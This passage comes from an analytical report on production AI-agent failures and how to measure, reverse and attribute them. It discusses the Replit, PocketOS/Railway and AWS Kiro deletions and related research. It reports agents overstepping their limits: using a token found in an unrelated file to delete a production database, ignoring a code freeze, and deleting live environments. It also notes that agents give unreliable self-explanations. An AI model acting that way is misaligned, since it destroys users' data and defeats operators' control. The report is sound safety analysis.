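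The vendor also needs to hear about the failures. If customers report one in 50, the vendor hears about only five of the expected 250, and the failure rate appears to be 1 in 100,000. In an example from *Missing data as data*, finding no burglaries is much better evidence that none happened if 99% of residents answered than if 10% did. Drug regulators have the same worry, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and their guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports.

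Records also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Within seven months of the Replit deletion, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure and point out that even more testing would be needed if it changed. Old records keep some value because a new model may behave much like the old one and often works with the same harness and permissions. But the vendor can't be sure how much of the old record still applies, and a change meant to fix one fault may introduce another. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure.

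They also give a formula for how much to trust a development process based on its past successes. If all n previous products met the requirement and the observer has no other information, the expected chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a vendor whose last five models were all safe enough, that is 6/7, or 86%, which few people would consider high enough to give an agent access to their only copy of a database.

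The large vendor can keep up with model updates if it is looking for fairly common failures. At 500,000 tasks a year, it collects 30,000 in about three weeks, enough to tell whether a new model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. It could tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 after about five weeks. For failures a thousand times rarer, that comparison would need 47 million tasks on each model, which would take 94 years, longer than any vendor will keep a model. Pooling therefore works well for failures that affect a few customers every week, but poorly for one that might destroy a large company once in a decade.

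### Multiplying safeguards

A vendor might try to avoid running so many episodes by testing each safeguard separately. Suppose the agent proposes a disastrous command once in 2,000 tasks, and a second model that reviews its commands misses one disastrous command in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one disaster in 200,000 tasks, and the vendor needs only a moderate amount of data to estimate each rate.

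The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's misses are independent of the agent's mistakes. Butler and Finelli examined a similar hope for flight computers, that program versions written by separate teams would rarely fail together. In their example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail simultaneously around once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely show no simultaneous failure.

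They also report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. One explanation, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

Something similar could easily happen with agents. If a production database's name makes it look like a test copy, the agent and the reviewing model may both be fooled. The reviewer may still prevent a lot of damage, but to find out how much, the vendor has to observe how often the two fail together, which means waiting for the rare events it hoped not to have to wait for. For the same reason, the fact that 80% of calls in Anthropic's sample had some safeguard can't be translated into a reduction in risk.

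### Learning from one failure, or none

Some lessons can be learned without knowing the failure rate. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn from very few events and describes two strategies, getting more out of each event and simulating events that haven't happened. The Flight Safety Foundation applies the idea to aviation and recommends treating a single accident or hazard as a detailed story instead of one data point.

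An engineer who understands how the parts of a system fit together can often remove a whole class of failures after a single event, however often they occur. Replit's shared database is a good example. Nobody needed to run 47,000 tasks to see the danger in it. Replit may not have needed even one deletion like Lemkin's, since it had announced separate databases before he lost his records.

But people can also learn the wrong thing from a good story, as many readers did from the Replit agent's "panic." March and colleagues ask how organizations balance the need to agree on what happened against the need to get it right. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (Rerup and Zbaracki, 2021) adds that earlier accounts overlooked conflict and politics. A vendor, a model developer and an angry customer each have reasons to prefer a different explanation, and one event may not provide enough evidence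 to show which is right.

Simulated tasks can supply more events. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) caution in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that once computers can run huge numbers of tests, the limit becomes doubt about whether the tests are realistic and correctly scored.

Vendors can also count smaller violations in real use, as airlines could with crew errors. Suppose an agent ignores a code freeze in one of every 50 tasks it does during a freeze, usually by making a harmless edit. Telling it apart from an agent that does so half as often takes about 2,300 tasks during freezes per agent, about a twentieth of the number needed to compare the rates of serious damage used earlier. A large vendor could run that comparison for every new model.

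A model might stop making the harmless edits and still, very occasionally, delete a database during a freeze. The smaller violations are a good guide to the serious ones only if the two rise and fall together, and checking that requires a fair number of serious failures.

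## What makes an agent's action irreversible

A vendor that learns from serious failures needs customers who can survive them, which depends largely on whether somebody can undo the damage. Lemkin recovered his records only because Neon had kept a history of his database. The danger of a command therefore depends on the system around it as well as the command itself, and an engineer has to consider both.

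### Reversible by whom, by when and at what cost

Whether an agent's action is reversible depends on the action, the system it acts on, the time available and the cost the owner will accept. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's product photos. If there is a backup, an engineer can restore them in ten minutes. If there isn't, a photographer can retake them in two weeks for a few thousand dollars, which the shop could accept in February but not in early December, during the holiday shopping season.

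*POLAR* (2026) starts from a simpler definition used in classical planning, an older branch of AI. Under this definition, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. The definition leaves out the deadline and the price, and it doesn't specify who has to carry out the sequence.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for putting everything back exactly as it was. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever wants it back must be able to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

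A backup can't fix a leak, because it can't take back data that outsiders have copied. If an agent publishes a password, the firm can delete the post and change the password, but a stranger who has already used it to download the customer list still has the list. Payments and messages also often have no literal undo, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, because the agent doesn't own what it has changed. Refunding a charge returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment while waiting for it.

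*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a harness can always return the model to an earlier point by deleting the agent's working text after that point, but can only partly undo the agent's changes to the outside world. An agent restored this way may have no record of an email it sent.

Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can call, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for tools whose effects are hardest to undo, such as those that send content to outsiders. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 of the other 203 in R4. About a fifth of all the tools were therefore in R4, while 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. However, a count of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one.

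The grades are only drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the originals and nearly all the rest were stricter. Some of the differences were about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could carry out the recovery. If the scale's designers find these questions hard, an agent choosing its next command will probably get some of them wrong.

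### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted its database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a day after the data loss.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the production system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a rented disk. For that it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete production data.

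The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, identified only by a long code. Railway's software accepted the token and did not require confirmation. The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

Sources give different dates for the incident. Crane mentions a Railway announcement of April 23, "the day before our incident," which puts the incident on Friday, April 24. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, is dated April 27. Crane's date is more credible because he was there, and April 27 is probably when the story was in the news.

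The OECD entry also reports a 30-hour outage, but the software was probably down for less time than that. Crane's "30+ hours" was how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records that lasted beyond the 30 hours.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the loss as irretrievable. On April 27 Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and the outlet's follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), reported an apparently complete restoration. Railway had kept another copy. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company stores "disaster backups"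 for every customer at a separate site in case a data center fails. The restoration took about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*.

Railway could have reversed the deletion all along, but Crane could not reverse it until somebody at Railway helped him, and the harm from waiting grew by the hour. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from the old backup, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

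Recovering the database couldn't undo the disruption that Saturday. It may even have created extra work, because somebody had to merge the recovered data with what the rental firms had entered in the stopgap database over the weekend.

Railway's dashboard already held a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it, but its API erased the volume at once. Railway's main change was to extend the delay to the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announces the change and cites the agent's deletion as the reason. Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. Crane had complained about this process, writing that every token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower types existed, but admitted that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

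### The Swedish television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted a whole season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. According to Örn's summary of the report (*TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, 2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and hundreds of days of work were permanently lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

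TV4 then investigated and blamed human error. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 found no AI was involved and that its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers are re-editing the season for broadcast in 2027.

The lost edit and the postponement are well confirmed, but the agent's role isn't. TV4 commissioned the show, so it isn't neutral, but its account comes from a named executive, while the other version still depends on *Aftonbladet*'s unnamed sources. Unless better evidence appears, the incident shouldn't count as an agent failure.

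The television case is still a useful comparison with PocketOS, because the effect of deleting data doesn't depend on who deleted it. PocketOS had a good copy that it couldn't reach. The television producers could reach their raw footage, but they had lost the season they edited from it. They can make another version with months of editing, though it might not be identical. They could not have finished it in time for the premiere, which was only a month away.

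### Making actions undoable

The simplest protection is a snapshot, a copy of a system's state at one moment. It has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, and someone has to have tested that it works. Even then, restoring it can destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else to another paragraph, and then restored the snapshot, which removed both edits. Comparing and merging the versions instead kept the later edit but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The loss can be harder to spot in a database. If an agent creates a table and a customer's order is saved in it, deleting the table erases the order but leaves the database looking exactly as it did before the agent started.

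Delayed deletion, also called soft delete, hides data at first and erases it only after a waiting period. Railway waits 48 hours. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software, describes a 30-day trash in *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. A 48-hour wait may be too short, because a volume that an agent deletes on Friday afternoon is erased on Sunday afternoon, before many small firms have checked their systems. Roboflow also lets users empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that can skip the waiting period and erase the data permanently.

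A database branch is a working copy that shares the original's stored data until one of the two changes, so even a large database can be branched quickly. An agent can try a risky change on a branch, and the operator can delete the branch if the change goes badly. Railway's staged changes similarly let a user review infrastructure modifications before they take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed this review by sending its request directly to the API.

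A database transaction keeps a group of changes provisional until the program commits them, and until then the database can cancel them all together. This suits work that takes milliseconds, but an agent may spend minutes reading logs between two commands, and an open transaction can keep other users waiting for the same records during that time. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that long or heavily shared transactions can cause severe slowdowns or force the system to cancel other work that depended on them.

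Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way around this for databases. They split a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits by itself. Each step also has a compensating transaction, C, that makes up for it. If the work fails after step j, the system runs

Cⱼ, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

For example, a shop reserves a bicycle, charges a card and books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the card and then releases the bicycle. Other customers can use the database throughout, but they can also see the intermediate steps. One of them may have been told that the bicycle was sold out and bought one elsewhere, so compensation amends what happened without fully restoring the earlier state.

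A programmer can write the compensating steps for a fixed process in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the compensating steps must be worked out too. Some systems leave this to the model, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model may supply the wrong details, such as which payment to refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the operator label actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and require explicit permission for those that are not compensable. It also says that current production software is further from supporting rollback than any other part of its design. Rollback is rare in research too, with only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offering any mechanism for it.

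Undoing an action also requires knowing whether it happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a remote service carry out a request and then dropping its confirmation, so that the agent saw only an error. If the request was to charge a customer $1,200, retrying charges them twice. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault, but when it occurred they recovered properly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simple retrying produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

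The main models tested were small (3 and 8 billion parameters) and the harness did the retrying, so the 53% reflects the tools at least as much as the models' judgment. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between carrying out actions and recovering from failures in two newer commercial models. A common remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so the service can detect and ignore repeats. The agents recovered every time on the three services that supported such keys, but retrying always produced duplicates on five that had neither keys nor a suitable database rule.

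### Stratus and its undo agent

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that repairs cloud services without human help and can undo its repairs. Separate agents detect failures, diagnose them, repair them and undo repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, and only one agent at a time may change anything.

Before each attempted repair, Stratus records the state of the system and gives it a severity score:

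severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w reflect how much each kind of trouble matters. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands, and Stratus computes the score again. If the score is no higher and the system hasn't crashed, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a list of the changes and reverses each one.

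In one of the paper's examples, severity starts at 15. The agent shuts down a service, raising severity to 24, then restarts the service from a faulty software image, raising severity to 30. Stratus undoes both steps, and severity returns to 15. The original fault is still there, but the agent can try something else.

Stratus requires every change to have an undo. It refuses commands that don't have one or replaces them with a version that does, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, makes this easier because engineers describe the state they want and the software works towards it. Undoing a change often just means giving Kubernetes the old description again.

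On two benchmarks of cloud failures, Stratus repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. Chen and colleagues credit much of this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, which are old models. Newer models presumably need fewer attempts, so undo may add less to their success rate, but it would still limit the damage when they fail.

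The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures. If a repair makes the shop save wrong prices without triggering an alert, the score doesn't rise and Stratus keeps the change. Customers also see the states during a repair, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden" because the other agents don't see them. In the example, the service became twice as bad before it returned to where it started. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a system interacts with the outside world. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that includes Stratus, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

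### Power and industrial equipment

All these techniques work because computers can copy information exactly. Operators can't save and restore the physical state of a turbine in the same way. If an agent sets a valve wrongly, an operator can put the setting back, but that doesn't cool an overheated motor or separate two chemicals that have mixed. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. Restoring every digital setting afterwards would not have repaired the generator.

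Plants therefore depend on prevention. Protective relays and interlocks cut off equipment when it leaves its safe range, whatever the control software commands, much as a read-only permission blocks a delete command. In guidance published with other governments in December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies advise operators using AI in industrial control to keep people in the loop and build in failsafes.

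In 2018, Google let a machine-learning system directly control the cooling in several of its data centers. The local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and engineers could take over at any time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the system was a specialized optimizer with a narrow set of actions, and temperatures in a large building change slowly enough for people to step in. A language-model agent that switches high-voltage lines would have far less margin for error.

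### Do irreversible losses teach anything?

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it can try again. Stratus benefits from further tries within a single incident, and *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that benefits across incidents. After each repair, the agent writes instructions for fixing that kind of fault and a small program that recognizes it. Across 11 applications, this cut the time needed to fix recurring faults by 52%. But these were test applications, which the researchers could break as often as they liked. A firm that has lost the only copy of its orders can't go back and try a different command, and it may go out of business before it can use what the agent learned.

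An irreversible loss ends trial and error for the victim, but the provider and its other customers can still learn from it. If PocketOS had gone bankrupt that weekend, Railway would still have known which request deleted the volume and how to delay the next such request. The exception is a loss so large that it ruins everyone who could have learned from it, and none of the incidents here comes close to that.

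Whenever a customer restores a volume during the 48 hours, Railway can also record a deletion that somebody regretted. Such rescues are probably much more common than disasters, so counting them would help make up for the shortage of data on rare events. However, the companies that build the agent and the model would see the count only if Railway shared it.

Railway's record allows an unusually direct test of the claim that large losses teach more than small ones because nobody can ignore them. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted to Railway's support forum on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API request and losing a production database. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as documented. The employee added that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and the thread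 later closed automatically.

So Railway already knew about the danger and had the remedy in its dashboard. It may also have had a copy of that customer's data, if its disaster backups covered everyone as Abdelwahab later wrote, but the employee didn't mention these backups. After Crane's post spread, Railway found a copy of his data within days and changed the API for all its customers.

This partly supports the claim, since the publicized loss led to a change that the quiet one hadn't. But both customers had lost a production database through the same request, and the most obvious difference was publicity. A customer with a small audience could lose just as much without prompting Railway to change anything. In another thread, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo complained that Railway's own built-in agent had deleted a database and the disk holding its data. Nobody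 replied to the report or has confirmed it.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from news coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* names the agent in its headline but reports TV4's denial in the body of the article. A producer who read only the headline might ban agents from the server and never check whether the backups work.

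## Tracing a failure to the model, the permissions or the operator

What people blame for a failure determines which company loses business and what they change to prevent another. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's orders. The owner may blame the model and switch to an agent built on a different one, but give it the same password. If the owner blames the password instead, they will replace it with one that doesn't allow deletions and probably keep the agent.

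Wrong attribution also weakens market feedback. Suppose a vendor loses ten customers for each deletion that people blame on it, but people blame it for only one in five of the deletions it could have prevented. It then loses an average of two customers per preventable deletion instead of ten, so it has less reason to prevent them. Blame for the other four falls on companies that may have nothing to fix. After PocketOS's loss, for example, a customer could have blamed Anthropic, Cursor, Railway or PocketOS itself.

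### Changing one component at a time

A counterfactual test can help distinguish between the possible causes. The investigator asks whether the damage would still have happened if one component had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup volume at 95% and decides to delete old backups. The agent assumes that a folder named "active" holds backups the system is still writing, but the folder holds the only copies from which the firm could restore its database. The agent deletes them, and its role (a named set of permissions) allows the command.

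| Candidate cause | Change to imagine | Would the backups have survived? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another model gets the same task and information | Probably, if it checked what "active" meant |
| Harness | The harness asks a person before any deletion | Yes, if the person knew the folder |
| Permissions | The agent's role can't delete backups | Yes |
| Infrastructure design | The storage keeps deleted files for a week | Yes, if somebody noticed in time |
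| Operator | An engineer does the job by hand with the same role | Probably, if the engineer knew the system |

All five answers lean towards yes because the loss required all five conditions at once. Shares of blame therefore don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose an agent with a broad role wipes out a live system once in 500 tasks, an engineer with the same role does so once in 10,000, and neither can do it with a narrow role. Narrowing the agent's role would prevent all of these losses, and giving the work back to engineers would prevent 95% of them.

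In this example, the agent is 20 times as likely as a person to make the mistake. Companies often say in their defense that a person could have made the same mistake, which is true here but leaves out the difference in likelihood.

Knowing that the agent had permission also doesn't settle much, because an authorized change can still be disastrous. In a test of the review step by He and Yu, which used 500 invented infrastructure changes, a single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, while a panel of reviewers with different models and specialties approved 0.3%. The scenarios were artificial and the system was a prototype, but the difference is large enough to treat the harness as a serious possible cause even when the agent's role grants too much access.

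The test can give the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough. If a faulty cleanup script was going to delete the same folder an hour later, removing the agent wouldn't have saved the backups, and neither would fixing the script. Under the test, neither counts as a cause, so the investigator has to consider changing both at once. Such cases may not be rare. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task, and found that a second, independent fault also contributed in 34 of them.

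### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, went down in mid-December 2025 in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, sources told a newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. A senior employee called this outage and another involving the coding assistant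 Amazon Q Developer "small but entirely foreseeable."

Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls," not AI. It told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

The two accounts agree that an engineer was using Kiro, that the permissions were too broad, that Cost Explorer stopped working in one region, and that AWS's core services kept running. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its own figure for how long it lasted. In its post, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

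They disagree about the cause and about the other outage. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be about which part of the company it affected. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates.

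The counterfactual test is clearest for permissions. If the engineer's role had been as narrow as Amazon intended, the deletion would presumably have failed. A second engineer who saw a plan to delete a live environment would probably also have objected. Better infrastructure might have helped by letting engineers rebuild the environment in minutes.

The harness is harder to judge. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default, and that users can configure which actions it may take. So either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps as part of a larger plan, or somebody had set Kiro not to ask, but Amazon hasn't said which.

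Nobody outside Amazon can say whether another model, or an engineer typing the commands, would have deleted the environment. Deleting and rebuilding is routine in cloud work, so an engineer might well have done the same, but one who knew customers were using the system would more likely have built the replacement first.

Amazon's evidence therefore supports blaming the permissions but does little to clear the agent. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro, but a more careful choice by Kiro would also have prevented the harm that day, even with the broad role. Headlines that blamed only the AI made the opposite mistake by ignoring the permissions.

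Amazon's interests also matter, because it was the operator, the vendor and the infrastructure provider. As GeekWire points out, it sells such tools to AWS customers, who will worry more about an agent that deletes live systems than about an engineer's mistake. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and readers can't tell how much of the session those sources saw.

Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. A company would add peer review after an engineer's mistake too, so the rule is consistent with either account of the failure, although The Decoder argues that the measures fit poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If it covers only people, an engineer with approved access could still let an agent work unreviewed.

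Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It credits the safeguards to its Correction of Error process, which reviews incidents internally whether or not customers notice them.

A record of the session would settle much of the dispute if it included the task, everything Kiro read, the commands it proposed and each approval. Comparing the role's intended and actual permissions would show how far the configuration was off. Amazon could also rerun the task on a copy of the environment with Kiro, with other models and with a few engineers. If Kiro chose deletion in one attempt out of 20, Amazon would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. To test the claim of coincidence, Amazon would have to compare how often similar changes cause damage with and without AI tools.

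Amazon has or could produce all of this evidence, and The Decoder reports that the company posted an internal postmortem. AWS publishes only about one full postmortem a year, according to The Stack, so customers will probably never see the evidence.

### Amazon's second rebuttal, March 2026

A similar argument followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. A briefing note for a staff meeting about the outages, seen by the Financial Times, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that the note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. According to Fortune, CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference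 to AI before the meeting.

Amazon published another rebuttal, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved code written by AI, and that AWS was not affected. It also denied the report in Ars Technica's headline that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first report.

Amazon said that in the one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have. Yet Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI." That is hard to accept under the counterfactual test, because the engineer would probably not have made the error with correct advice. An up-to-date wiki would probably also have prevented it, and better containment would have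 limited the damage, so the AI tool was one of at least three causes.

Amazon may have deleted the reference to hide an embarrassing cause, or because somebody checked the draft and found that it exaggerated the role of AI. An outsider would need the separate findings on each incident to tell which.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

Operators often ask the agent why it did something, but its answer is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin's agent said it had panicked, and Crane put his agent's written "confession" in the title of his post.

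A model asked to explain a deletion bases its answer on the text it has been given: the task, the earlier commands, their output, and a message from an angry customer. It can name the rule it broke because the rule is in that text. A different model given the same text could write an equally convincing confession to something it never did. The wording of the question also affects the answer, since "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the model ignored them.

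Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone reading a transcript, including an agent reading its own, can see what came before a failure but can't tell which of those events caused it. They want investigators to restore the agent and its environment to a point before the failure, change only the history that the agent sees, and let it continue.

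Replit's agent said it ran a destructive command because it panicked at an empty database. Replit could have tested this explanation by restoring the project to the moment before the command, then running the agent 100 times with the empty query result and 100 times with a normal one. If the agent ran the command in 30 of the first 100 runs and 2 of the second, the empty result would be a likely cause. Similar numbers in both sets would rule it out as the main cause.

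Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe other changes an investigator could make, such as correcting an earlier error, replacing part of the history with harmless text of the same length, or attributing the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, models corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared as their own thought. In another, which changed the environment instead of the history, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

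These experiments support causal claims that no transcript could. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied their proposed standard to an agent's behavior, and an operator with a broken shop has little time for 200 reruns. The agent's explanation can still save time by pointing to a file or command that an engineer can check in the logs. Reasoning that the model wrote before the command deserves somewhat more weight, because the model had it as input when it produced the command, but it still may not be the real reason.

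### Programs that search for the faulty step

A vendor with thousands of failures can't have engineers rerun each one, so researchers have tried to automate attribution. Much of this work starts from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions, for example by searching the web. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure.

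In early tests, leading reasoning models traced failures with an accuracy generally below 10%, according to *AgenTracer*. A small model trained for the task scored up to 18 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

The Who&When dataset recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this omission made at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures with complete inputs, outputs and configurations. An AI investigator with the full record identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the exact step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and configurations, it identified the step in about 17%. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the task raised its step accuracy to 33.3%.

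Methods for tracing failures score much higher on failures that researchers create. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of these, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the researchers kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so they know the cause of each failure. The method in Duan, Li and colleagues' *RecordRoute* (2026) picked the exact step 90.86% of the time on the 6,257 text runs, but only 27.06% of the time on natural failures from TraceElephant.

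The gap is partly due to run length. Artificial runs have about six candidate steps each and natural ones about 27, so a random guess is less likely to be right on a natural run. The method also had far fewer natural failures to train on.

The inserted errors are also easier to recognize. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that judged each step's reasoning without comparing it with the rest of the run. In the two agent systems that recorded reasoning, it found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. On one of these systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56% to 59% without special training.

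Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored nearly 100%, apparently by picking the last step with recorded reasoning. The agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so that step was almost always the faulty one. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the untrained models they tested fell by at most nine.

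Xu and Gao compared natural and inserted failures on another dataset, AFTraj. A classifier that saw only the words of the current turn identified 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified 54.5% of the natural ones. The percentages for natural failures are rough because there were only 55 of them. For real incidents, a vendor should expect the best current tools to find the exact step perhaps a third to half of the time.

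Experts don't always agree on which step caused a failure. When they labeled the TraceElephant failures independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and another agent whose job is to check it lets it through, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its AI judge to favor the step where the mistake first entered. In the Cost Explorer case, TraceElephant's rule would attribute the failure to whoever should have reviewed Kiro's choice, and TRAJDEBUG's rule would attribute it to the choice itself. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts such disagreement and asks for a set of plausible causes with reasons for each, which seems the better approach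 for production failures.

Most of these datasets also leave out several likely causes of failure. They identify only the agent or step that went wrong, so they can't attribute a failure to a role with overly broad permissions. Wang and colleagues found no failures of human or organizational control in their 95 failed runs, because no humans took part in them. In at least 92 of the runs, no action changed a shared or outside system.

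Failure labels can also overlook the harness. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When had crashed when a model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinating one in 21 of those 25. They used Claude for most of their other classifications, with no human check of its consistency, but this result comes from a simple text search.

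It may be easier to automate the broader question of whether the agent failed or the task itself was defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that does this for coding agents. When the system used GPT-5.2 Codex and could run code, its agreement with human judgments was 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 among the humans themselves. Weaker models tended to misclassify the agent's failures as task defects, so a vendor that used one to sort incidents would get an overly favorable picture of its own agent.

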